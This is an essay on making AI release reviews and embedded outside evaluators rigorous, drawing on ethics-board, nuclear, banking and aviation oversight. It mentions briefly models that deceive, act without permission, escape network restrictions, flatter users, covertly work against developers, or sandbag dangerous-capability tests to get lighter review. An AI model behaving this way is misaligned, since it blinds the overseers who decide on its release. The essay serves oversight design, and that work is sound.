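GAO also invented a review board, whose president was a three-legged dog called Trooper, and registered it with HHS. It then named this board in an application for its fictitious device company. HHS approved the application, which would have let the company seek federal research money. According to a member of the subcommittee, the paperwork listed people called April Phuls and Timothy Wittless and a town called Chetesville.

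Three HHS employees handled about 300 board registrations and 300 applications a month. If each worked 160 hours a month and did nothing else, they would have had 48 minutes per item. Many of the registrations were probably renewals or amendments, which take less time. The law required HHS to consider whether the board named in an application was adequate, and the head of the office said he would need more staff to do so. But HHS officials also told GAO that closer checks wouldn't be worthwhile even with more resources, because applicants for federal money would face much stricter checks later. The review seems to have become perfunctory partly because the staff were overloaded and partly because officials thought it was unimportant.

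The head of the office compared the register of boards to a phone book and said a listing was not an endorsement. But one of the two boards that refused the experiment said the number HHS had issued to the company gave it credibility. People who rely on an approval usually can't tell how much work went into it, so a perfunctory check can make the next reviewer less careful.

HHS had introduced the register as a reform after the 1998 investigation called for one, but it had become another form that nobody read closely. At an AI company, the group that approves a launch might similarly assume that the staff who approved the model's training had already examined its safety case, while those staff assumed that the launch review would be more thorough.

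### Signs of a perfunctory review

Outsiders can't see a reviewer's thinking, so they have to rely on the signs that careful reviewing tends to leave. Four are fairly easy to record: how often reviews change the decision, how many hours reviewers spend on each file, what questions they ask, and whether anyone records a dissent. Each can mislead, as the approval by Coast shows.

Reviewers who never change a decision may not be examining the submissions carefully, or they may be working with good developers who learn what reviewers will object to and fix it first. With few releases, the lack of changes could also be chance. If careful reviewers change one decision in ten on average, there is a 35% chance that they would change none in ten releases. A high rate of changes doesn't necessarily mean that the review is careful, either. Coast required a change to the consent form, which would count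 as an altered submission even though the experiment remained just as dangerous.

A very low number of hours is strong evidence that a review was perfunctory. GAO reported in 1996 that some ethics boards spent only one or two minutes on each review, which is too little time to assess an experiment on people. Above some minimum, hours are a less useful measure, because an expert may find the main flaw in an hour while a generalist may spend a week without understanding it. Total hours also don't show how the work was divided. Seven people might log an hour each when one has read the plan and the other six have read that person's recommendation.

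Questions are probably the most informative of the four, because reviewers are unlikely to ask for a missing animal study unless they have noticed it is missing. The two boards that refused GAO's experiment differed from Coast most clearly in what they asked to see. But the number of questions is a poor measure, since a reviewer can ask twenty about wording, and a very clear safety case may leave little to ask. The answers also matter. Coast's doctor asked the right question about the FDA, but the board voted without an answer.

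Recorded dissent shows that someone formed an independent opinion and felt able to state it, but its absence proves little. Coast approved the experiment unanimously, and one of the boards that rejected it was also unanimous. A group that talks until it agrees may have had a fierce argument that the minutes omit. A long record of dissent can also mislead, because it may come from one member who objects to everything and whom the others have stopped listening to.

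All four signs also become less reliable once people know they are being measured. A company that sets a minimum of ten hours per review may get forms that say "ten hours", much as the Army got counselling dates that never fell on a weekend. GAO's method is harder to satisfy with paperwork. An AI company could put a known error into a safety case, such as a test result that doesn't support the claim it accompanies, and see whether the reviewers find it. The company would have to withdraw the error before the decision, and reviewers who resented the trick might trust the evaluators less.

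### What is public about AI releases

The clearest example of a changed release decision came in September 2026, when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it was dishonest and tended to act without permission. A company whose safety process was a formality would probably have launched it. The decision also went further than any finding available to the Safety Advisory Group under OpenAI's framework, which doesn't include a flat refusal.

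It is weaker evidence about the quality of OpenAI's reviewers. It is unclear from the public explanation whether SAG raised the problem, agreed with evaluators who had already raised it, or had little to do with the decision. Dishonesty and overstepping permission are not among the three fields that SAG tracks for severe harm, so the objection may have come from elsewhere in the company. The problem may also have been so obvious from the test results that someone who read only the summary would have stopped the launch.

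The timing also matters, because people read reports about disobedient models more carefully soon after an incident. The announcement came two months after the Hugging Face break-in and eight days after another model got past OpenAI's network restrictions. A better test of the process would be whether, in a quiet month, reviewers found a problem that the scores didn't show. OpenAI may have had such cases, but a company rarely announces a flaw that it fixed before anyone outside knew about the model.

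In its earlier handling of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gathered more evidence before it classed the model as Critical in cybersecurity. Somebody evidently wasn't satisfied with the first results, and the extra work led to a stricter classification. This is a more encouraging sign than a long list of tests would be, although the public account again doesn't separate what the reviewers did from what the evaluators did.

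Information on the other signs is scarce. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes its reviewers' hours, and SAG's single recommendation can hide a dissent. The public mostly can't see what reviewers asked or whether the executives answered, but Anthropic's board and trustees can, because they receive the internal criticism of each Risk Report.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The complaint contains only the state's allegations, so it is not evidence that any of OpenAI's reviews were perfunctory, but the lawsuit could eventually produce such evidence. In a US civil case, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. If the claims involve release decisions, these documents might include reviewers' comments on drafts, messages about deadlines, or objections that never reached a final report. Such records would show far more than a system card does about how closely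 anyone had read the evidence.

The threat of a lawsuit can also make these records less informative. A reviewer who knows that a court may read her notes might raise a doubt in conversation instead of writing it down, or a company's lawyers might advise her to. Future reviews would then contain fewer written questions and dissents, even if the reviewers worked as carefully as before.

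## Full-time reviewers from outside, placed in the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer for a period, with access to its internal systems and staff. Someone who is in the office every day is more likely to learn how closely the company examined its safety evidence than someone who reads its published documents. An embedded evaluator can also review full-time and have specialist knowledge without being paid by the company that wants to release the model. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced such arrangements in autumn 2026, on quite different terms.

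Outside assessors had usually seen much less. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside assessment, none of which requires the assessor to work inside the company: independent tests of a model, reviews of the company's test methods, and specialists' opinions after trying the model.

Reviewers also often had little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to assess Astra before its release but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. It narrowed its assessment to fit. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of the research group Palisade told NPR that outsiders commonly get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model.

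The developer could also control what outsiders published. When METR, a non-profit evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the test (METR, 2026).

### METR's six people at Anthropic

In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding evaluators, and on 15 October the company announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters reported that their access is roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and the company cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in a few defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

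It is unclear whether METR can see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Reuters described all three as off limits, but a shorter version of its report, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, mentions them only as things METR may have to leave out of its publications. The difference matters because an assessor who has seen a model's design can use it to interpret a strange test result, even if she can't publish the design.

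Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The day before this access was announced, METR had proposed that developers should also allow private interviews with staff. Privacy matters because an engineer who thinks a test was badly run may not say so with a manager in the room.

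METR's earlier work for Anthropic shows what embedding could add. When METR (2026) reviewed one section of the company's February risk report, it received redacted passages, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to about two dozen questions. It found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the section relied on a survey about use of the model that had too small a sample and badly framed questions. METR could find these faults from documents, but an evaluator embedded in the company could also talk to the people who answered the survey, or compare their answers with records of what the model did.

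The publication terms could have been stricter. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

The fear of leaks is reasonable, since METR also works inside OpenAI. METR (2026) assigns sensitive information to one of six confidentiality levels and limits who can discuss it. But METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

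### Access in three tiers

Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators, and so far only METR is in the highest. An evaluator in the lowest tier investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. An evaluator in the middle tier receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it can challenge in public. An evaluator in the top tier has similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

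SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous report. This is a sensible use of a specialist, because SecureBio can apply its knowledge of biology to one chapter without understanding the whole company. Its dependence on Anthropic's approval is harder to defend, because readers of a favourable review can't be sure that Anthropic would have allowed an unfavourable one. Anthropic has said that after this review it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish.

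The consulting firm Accenture is a less independent partner of Anthropic. Its AI business, Faculty, is to evaluate Anthropic's models. NPR reported that these evaluators would have employee-like access, though Reuters later described every partnership except METR's as at an early stage, with more limited access. Another part of Accenture promotes Anthropic's products to businesses, so an evaluator might have to publish findings that make those products harder for her colleagues to promote.

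METR has fewer commercial ties but also faces pressure. It takes no payment for its evaluations, according to METR's *Featured Research*, though companies give it access to their models and free credits to use them. METR has acknowledged that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. It also works out of a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company employees. In August 2026 it reported raising around $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could probably afford to lose a company's free credits, but access to the models would be much harder to replace.

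### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares these agreements to METR's arrangement with Anthropic. "Not stated" means the published descriptions do not give the information.

| Assessor and company | Task | Staff and length | Contact with employees | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
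| METR at Anthropic | Assess models, safety practices, incidents and risk management | Six people; length not stated | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Assess whether models could covertly work against the company undetected | Six people for four months | People OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest names | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information |
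| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in one large training run | Not stated | Not stated | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Examine the quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks; staff not stated | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyse what happens inside models during training | Not stated | Not stated | Some findings; mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

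Apollo has the most detailed terms. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that hard tests do not elicit this behaviour, that models have not attempted it while employees were using them, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims resemble the premises of a safety case, so Apollo can test each one separately.

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The promise is useful, but Apollo could find it hard to enforce because almost any embarrassing document about an unreleased model also contains intellectual property.

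Apollo also has to treat conversations differently from documents. It can publish what an employee tells an assessor only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo would have to find the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm the gap. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate.

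METR's task at OpenAI is much narrower than its task at Anthropic. It will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a larger project, a broad survey of how models misbehave. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment that will examine OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not agreed on its scope.

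Goodfire's role is closer to technical help than to review. Its researchers specialise in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and OpenAI's own staff will use their findings to make improvements. To thezvi, the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

### The pledge of employee-like access

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators and spoke of "employee-like access". Critics of the November agreements say that OpenAI has not kept the pledge.

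In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Employees are also the most likely to know about a problem that appears in no report, and some will stay silent if the assessors have to tell OpenAI that they got in touch.

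OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for its main safety claims.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, reportedly over how they shared information with outside collaborators, also criticised the terms. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for outsiders investigating the Hugging Face break-in, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni recalled that outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week, and that colleagues couldn't explain why this was necessary after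 Altman's pledge. The three have reason to resent OpenAI, but they also know more than most people about how it treats assessors.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral observer either. But the published terms alone support the main criticism, because assessors who can speak only to approved employees, about approved topics, for six weeks, don't have the access an ordinary employee has.

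OpenAI's defence is stronger if the November agreements are a first step. The terms it gives outside reviewers had already improved since the summer. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and the safety group Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the reviewers published only a summary of a 61-page report, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted, whereas Apollo can at least explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

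### What six people can cover

METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's team at OpenAI have six people each. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. He argued that reviewers with an employee's access also have as much to read as an employee, and that a team that also designs its own tests would spend most of its capacity keeping up. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the same arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

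Krell is right if auditing means examining everything the laboratory does, but six people can study a few questions very thoroughly. If Apollo's whole team works full-time for four months, it will have 24 person-months for four claims. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had about four person-months altogether.

Small teams have also tested monitoring systems successfully. According to METR's list of its work, one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. The pair who tested OpenAI's monitoring also found vulnerabilities. In a team of six, some members could repeat such exercises while others checked a chapter of a risk report against the underlying records or reconstructed an incident.

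Even full-time reviewers inside the company would have to sample its records. A training run can produce far more transcripts of a model's work than anyone can read, and employees keep adding records of everyday use, internal discussions and abandoned experiments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one transcript in 1,000 shows a model hiding a mistake. Reviewers who choose transcripts at random would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At ten minutes per transcript, six people would need roughly two weeks. If the behaviour occurred in one transcript in a million, they would need more than 40 years to have the same chance.

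AI can do some of the searching, though not yet very reliably. Three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face break-in for METR and a partner organisation, and spent six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. An agent might still find suspicious transcripts for a person to read, but if it found none, that would be only weak evidence that none existed.

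Random sampling also works only if the assessors can draw from the full set of records. METR can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the OpenAI run it is studying, but it can't use those samples to determine how models behaved in other runs. Similarly, if OpenAI chooses ten people for Apollo to interview, Apollo can infer little from their agreement about what everyone else thinks.

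Krell suggests embedding more researchers as models become more capable. More people would help most with sampling and unfamiliar subjects, but not with records the company refuses to show.

### Whether the assessors can stop a release

As the companies and assessors have described them, none of the five arrangements in the table gives an assessor a vote on a release or the power to delay one. Executives at both companies still make the release decisions. thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessors is checking whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Transluce and OpenAI intend to run a follow-on assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results inform release decisions.

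The assessors' main power is to publish, and how useful that is before a launch depends on when they do it. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, when the company had had the report for weeks. A finding that METR shares privately while executives are still deciding whether to launch could do more good, but outsiders would not know how the company responded.

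OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 before the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, could properly test its final safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious cybersecurity jailbreak they had verified. That may be true. The institute had the skill to check the claim but could not make OpenAI delay the launch.

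Assessors can also lose the work if a company withdraws. In a METR exercise that examined AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, any company could withdraw, and each approved the disclosure of its non-public information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it notes, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. That is reassuring about this exercise, but the right to withdraw still gives a company influence over how hard an evaluator presses it.

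A private assessor arguably shouldn't have a veto while companies choose their own assessors. A company could pick a lenient one and then cite its approval. Public regulators don't have this problem in the same form, because companies don't hire them.

### Inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A plant normally has at least two inspectors, who work there full-time, watch operators and maintenance crews, and read the plant's records of its problems.

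Federal rules require a nuclear plant's owner to give resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) office space and unannounced access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". METR's access at Anthropic is similar on paper, but the inspectors' access is set by law, and the owner can't negotiate it or choose the inspectors. Resident inspectors cannot run the plant, but the NRC can order a reactor to shut down based on what they find.

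The NRC also tries to keep its resident inspectors from getting too close to the plant, generally by moving them after seven years at most and restricting their financial and family ties to the plant's owner. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to inspect areas a resident may not know in depth, such as fire protection and radiation safety.

These arrangements failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. GAO, the congressional auditor, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have found the corrosion. Its resident inspectors had known about acid deposits on the lid and clogged air filters. They did not realise how serious these signs could be, so they did not fully describe them to NRC colleagues, some of whom might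 have recognised the danger.

The resident inspectors had plenty of time at the plant and could consult specialists, but they didn't know what to ask them. Confidentiality rules may also prevent embedded AI evaluators from describing an odd result to the one colleague who would understand it. METR, for example, limits which of its own staff can see its most sensitive information. A developer could reduce this risk by clearing a few specialists outside the building in advance.

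It is harder to show how many accidents resident inspectors have prevented. Every operating US plant has them, so there is no comparison group. Also, a fault that an inspector gets repaired early seldom attracts attention.

### Examiners in large banks

Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners that regulators station in the largest banks. Krell thought the comparison worked against Anthropic, because those examiners work in whole teams, rotate their staff and follow practices established over decades.

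Even a large team of reviewers inside a company can miss serious problems. JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion in 2012 on trades made by its chief investment office in London. In May 2012, *The New York Times* reported that about 110 examiners from two regulators were working inside the bank, but none was assigned full-time to that office. A Senate investigation in 2013 found that the office had broken its own risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. The bank's reports to a regulator recorded breaches, but examiners didn't follow up on them. The regulators had nearly 20 times as many people at the bank as METR has at Anthropic, but they still had to choose where to look, and they gave the London office too little attention.

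Familiarity can also make examiners reluctant to object. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to study its supervision of banks. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred too readily to the banks and a culture that discouraged them from speaking up. Regulators try to prevent this by rotating staff. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, moves the examiner in charge of a large bank after about five years. Rotating AI reviewers would somewhat reduce continuity from one model to the next.

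*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, 2020) also found evidence that close supervision works. It compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which receive more attention from supervisors, with similar banks that rank lower by size in another district. The banks that received more attention had less risky loans and steadier results, and they did not grow more slowly or earn less. The study measured supervisory attention in general, not the effect of having examiners on the premises, and those supervisors could require changes, which embedded AI evaluators could not.

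Examiners don't always use the power they have. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had noticed serious weaknesses but had not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough.

### Boeing's own employees as the regulator's representatives

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), instead allowed Boeing employees to do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft on its behalf. They knew the designs, worked in the same buildings as the engineers and could read documents that an outsider might never have heard of. But Boeing paid their salaries and managed their careers.

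Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated, and the pilot judged that delay catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the result, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

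The same report cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of the responding representatives perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures make it hard to rely on representatives to speak up, but they don't show that pressure explains the silence about the simulator test. A representative could have thought the issue was solved or that somebody else had reported it. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over who could represent it and made it an offence for company supervisors to interfere with the representatives' work.

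OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal reviewers are in a similar position to Boeing's representatives, but they are even less separate from the company because no regulator appoints them. METR's and Apollo's employees are more independent because their employers can discipline or promote them without asking the developer. But an assessor who hopes to be hired by Anthropic next year could feel some of the same pressure, and there is also a risk when someone reviews a company she recently left.

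Excluding everyone with such connections would leave few qualified reviewers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes laws on outside verification, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, said that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers.

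### Rules on who may review

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House accord, promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. ITPro reported that OpenAI counts its November agreements towards this commitment.

That wording leaves companies a lot of choice. Auditing and evaluating are different jobs, and few firms can do both well. "Independent" could describe a non-profit that takes no payment or a consulting firm with another contract at the same company. Evaluators have begun to set stricter terms for themselves. AEF-1 calls for them to disclose conflicts of interest and the conditions of each evaluation, and SecureBio follows additional principles. But disclosing these conditions doesn't oblige a company to give evaluators more time.

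Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and that changing this would take a law requiring outside evaluations and specifying how extensive they must be. The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require them to.

California legislators have considered regulating reviewers. The 2025 version of the bill AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits, and would have let people report auditors for misconduct. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI systems, and withdraw the designation from any that lost their independence from the AI industry. Later versions of both bills may differ. The power to withdraw a designation would matter most to an assessor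 who depends on a developer for access, because it would give her a reason to refuse terms the developer could otherwise insist on.

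## Arrangements that combine full-time staff with part-time experts

A company that can't hire full-time reviewers with all the knowledge it needs can split the work so that people with more time do the long reading and experts answer the hard questions. A full-time team can prepare the evidence for a part-time board. The company can also release experts from their main work for a while, reserve long reviews for the riskiest changes, or use AI for some of the reading.

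### A full-time team and a part-time board

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes two bodies for reviewing models that a company uses internally. Nearly everyone who wrote it was at Apollo Research, which now assesses OpenAI's models from inside the company. An Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff would test a model before employees could use it, apply the necessary restrictions and write a report. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would read the report, challenge its assumptions and make the final decision. If the board approved the model, it would also write rules for who could use the model and for what.

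The board could consist of independent experts appointed by the company, or of government officials if the model affects national security. Stix and colleagues prefer outsiders to employees because outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest and may be more willing to request further inquiries. Their proposal doesn't cover public launches, but a company could divide a launch review the same way.

This division saves experts time because board members don't have to run tests or reconstruct missing information, which took up part of the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case. A virologist who would never leave her laboratory for a full-time post might accept a seat on the board. But the company has to pay for the team and spend time explaining the evidence to people who weren't there when the team collected it. Homewood and colleagues point out that an outside compliance review also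 requires senior managers to negotiate its terms and may require lawyers to check what the reviewers can see. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate with the reviewers, a job that someone on the full-time team could do.

The board's main weakness is that it depends on the team's report. The team runs the tests and applies the restrictions, so the board is the only reviewer that didn't do the work itself. If the report omits a doubtful result, the board may never hear of it. Members may also rely on someone else's reading, as Coast's chair did when voting for the fictitious medical device. An AI company could reduce this risk by giving board members the test records and letting them question the evaluators directly.

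Stix and colleagues also suggest that the board could review internal use of the model every day. Board members with other jobs can't realistically do this, so the team would have to watch the logs and alert the board to anything unusual. The proposal allows a company to form the team from existing staff. If those staff kept their old jobs, both the board and the team would be part-time, and nobody would have time to prepare the file.

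The board would formally have more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, but Stix and colleagues concede that an outside board may not work if others can disband or overrule it. They cite OpenAI's previous board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement on AI releases. The closest evidence is from the US State Department, where two part-time deputies appeared to cope well when each had a limited task and a colleague who followed the contract closely.

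### What a part-time board costs

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) compares board members working about 40 hours a week, 15 to 20 hours, and one or two hours. None of the existing outside boards seemed to require full-time work. The paper predicts that full-time members would be much harder to find, because the expertise is scarce and qualified people have other obligations or opportunities.

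The table shows two of these boards. Axon makes Tasers and body cameras for police, and Meta's Oversight Board rules on disputed posts on Facebook and Instagram.

| Board | Members | Time | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axon's AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board | 11 | Two official meetings a year, with contact in between | $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 per meeting attended and travel |
| Meta's Oversight Board | 22 | Part-time | Reportedly a six-figure salary |

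An Axon board member who attended both meetings would have earned $15,000 a year, so the whole board would have cost $165,000 plus travel. At $100,000 or more each, Meta's board members would cost at least $2.2 million a year. A large AI developer could afford either, so money is probably a smaller obstacle than finding people to serve.

Nine of the 11 members of Axon's ethics board resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Having the members work more hours would not have solved this, because the company bypassed the board. A contract can make an outside board's decisions binding, but Schuett and colleagues note that the board still can't force the company to obey, and the company would only be liable for breaking the contract.

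Part-time boards can also be slow to meet. Meta's Oversight Board has to give at least eight weeks' notice for in-person meetings and normally two days' notice for remote ones. A company that releases a major model every month couldn't wait eight weeks, so its board would have to meet remotely or schedule meetings before knowing what it would review. Schuett and colleagues also warn that a board may be unable to act if too many members have to attend or agree. If a model launches unless the board objects, failing to gather enough members has the same effect as approving the launch.

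How many hours a member needs depends on who prepares the file. Schuett and colleagues consider more time crucial when cases are complex and the stakes are high, as in a pre-release risk assessment. They also observe that senior people tend to have more expertise and influence, while junior people often do the actual work. One or two hours a week might be enough if a member receives a well-prepared file and three clear questions, but not if the member has to work out the questions first.

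### Protected time and rotation

A company can guarantee its own experts part of each week for reviewing, or move them into a reviewing role for a fixed term. Either way, the reviewers already know the subject, but they have less time to work on the company's models.

Guaranteeing an expert part of the week for reviews works only if someone else takes over the work she gives up. US commanders signed statements that soldiers overseeing contracts would have sufficient time, but some soldiers still didn't have enough. A company that promises a researcher one day a week should decide which project she will drop and who will take it on. It also needs a plan for emergencies in her main team, since executives who sat on other companies' boards missed more board meetings when their own employers were in trouble. Continuing her research keeps her knowledge current, but if she reviews only on Fridays,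 she may not read the answer to a question she asks on Friday afternoon until a week later.

A researcher who moves into reviewing full-time for a year doesn't have that delay. She also arrives knowing which tests her colleagues trust and which they privately think are useless. But that knowledge goes out of date, and she leaves just as she has become good at reviewing. If learning the job takes a month, it uses a sixth of a six-month term and an eighteenth of an 18-month term, but the longer term keeps her away from research for longer.

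Staggered terms preserve some continuity. If four reviewers serve one-year terms and one changes every three months, at least three of them always have three months' experience or more, whereas if all four change in January, nobody reviewing in February has seen an earlier model through the process. Renewable terms also help. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice, for up to nine years in total.

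A reviewer who will return to research is harder to protect. She may delay her old team's model and then rejoin that team six months later, under the manager whose launch she delayed. US nuclear inspectors usually avoid this problem because the regulator employs them and moves them between plants. An AI company could bar a researcher on rotation from reviewing a team she came from or expects to join, and have the head of reviewing set her pay during the rotation. But if most of the company works on the same flagship model, the bar would exclude nearly everyone who understands it. The company would then need an outsider, or at least someone without the same conflict, to check her conclusions.

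No AI developer seems to have published a comparison of its reviewers' work with and without protected time, or before and after a rotation. The case for both arrangements therefore depends on evidence from other fields and on Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of employees with more than one task.

### Sorting changes by risk

Expert reviewers have more time for important changes when they don't have to review trivial ones. Ziosi and colleagues write that one purpose of risk management is to rank efforts to reduce risk so that an organisation can decide where to put its resources. Stix and colleagues apply the same reasoning to capability thresholds, which let a company focus its evaluators on the systems that could do the most harm.

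Suppose a company makes 20 changes to its models in a year, four of them large. A full review takes 60 hours and a short one takes six. Fully reviewing every change would take 1,200 hours, while fully reviewing only the large ones and giving the rest short reviews would take 336. But if the company mistakes a large change for a small one and gives it a short review, the chance of finding a flaw falls from 83% to 16%, assuming the generalist's discovery rate from the earlier illustrative model.

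Who sorts the changes therefore matters. Meta used to require human reviewers to approve changes to its apps before launch. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) describes a newer process in which people review some projects, such as those with new risks, but the product teams decide when to ask for this. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, objected that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts, so they may not know enough to tell when a change isn't small. They also have a reason to call it small, because Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch.

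Reviewers are better placed to judge which changes are small because they have no stake in the launch, though overloaded reviewers may also be tempted to call too many changes small. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decides ambiguous cases, but someone first has to notice that a case is ambiguous and bring it to the group.

A fixed rule about which changes need extra review leaves less room for the temptation to skip it. Mozilla required an extra review for changes to the core of its software, and this rule was easy to apply because a developer can see which part of a program a change affects. A similar rule is harder to apply to an AI model, because a little extra training can change its behaviour across many subjects. The version of GPT-4o that flattered users, for example, was only an update to an existing model.

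Another weakness of thresholds based on test results is that a model could get a shorter review by deliberately underperforming on a dangerous-capability test. For this reason, Stix and colleagues want qualified experts to test for scheming before a company uses a highly advanced model internally.

If a reviewer notices something odd during a short review, she should be able to start a full review without asking the product team, because the update may have been misclassified. Many small updates can add up to a large change, so reviewers should compare each update with both the previous version and the last version that had a full review.

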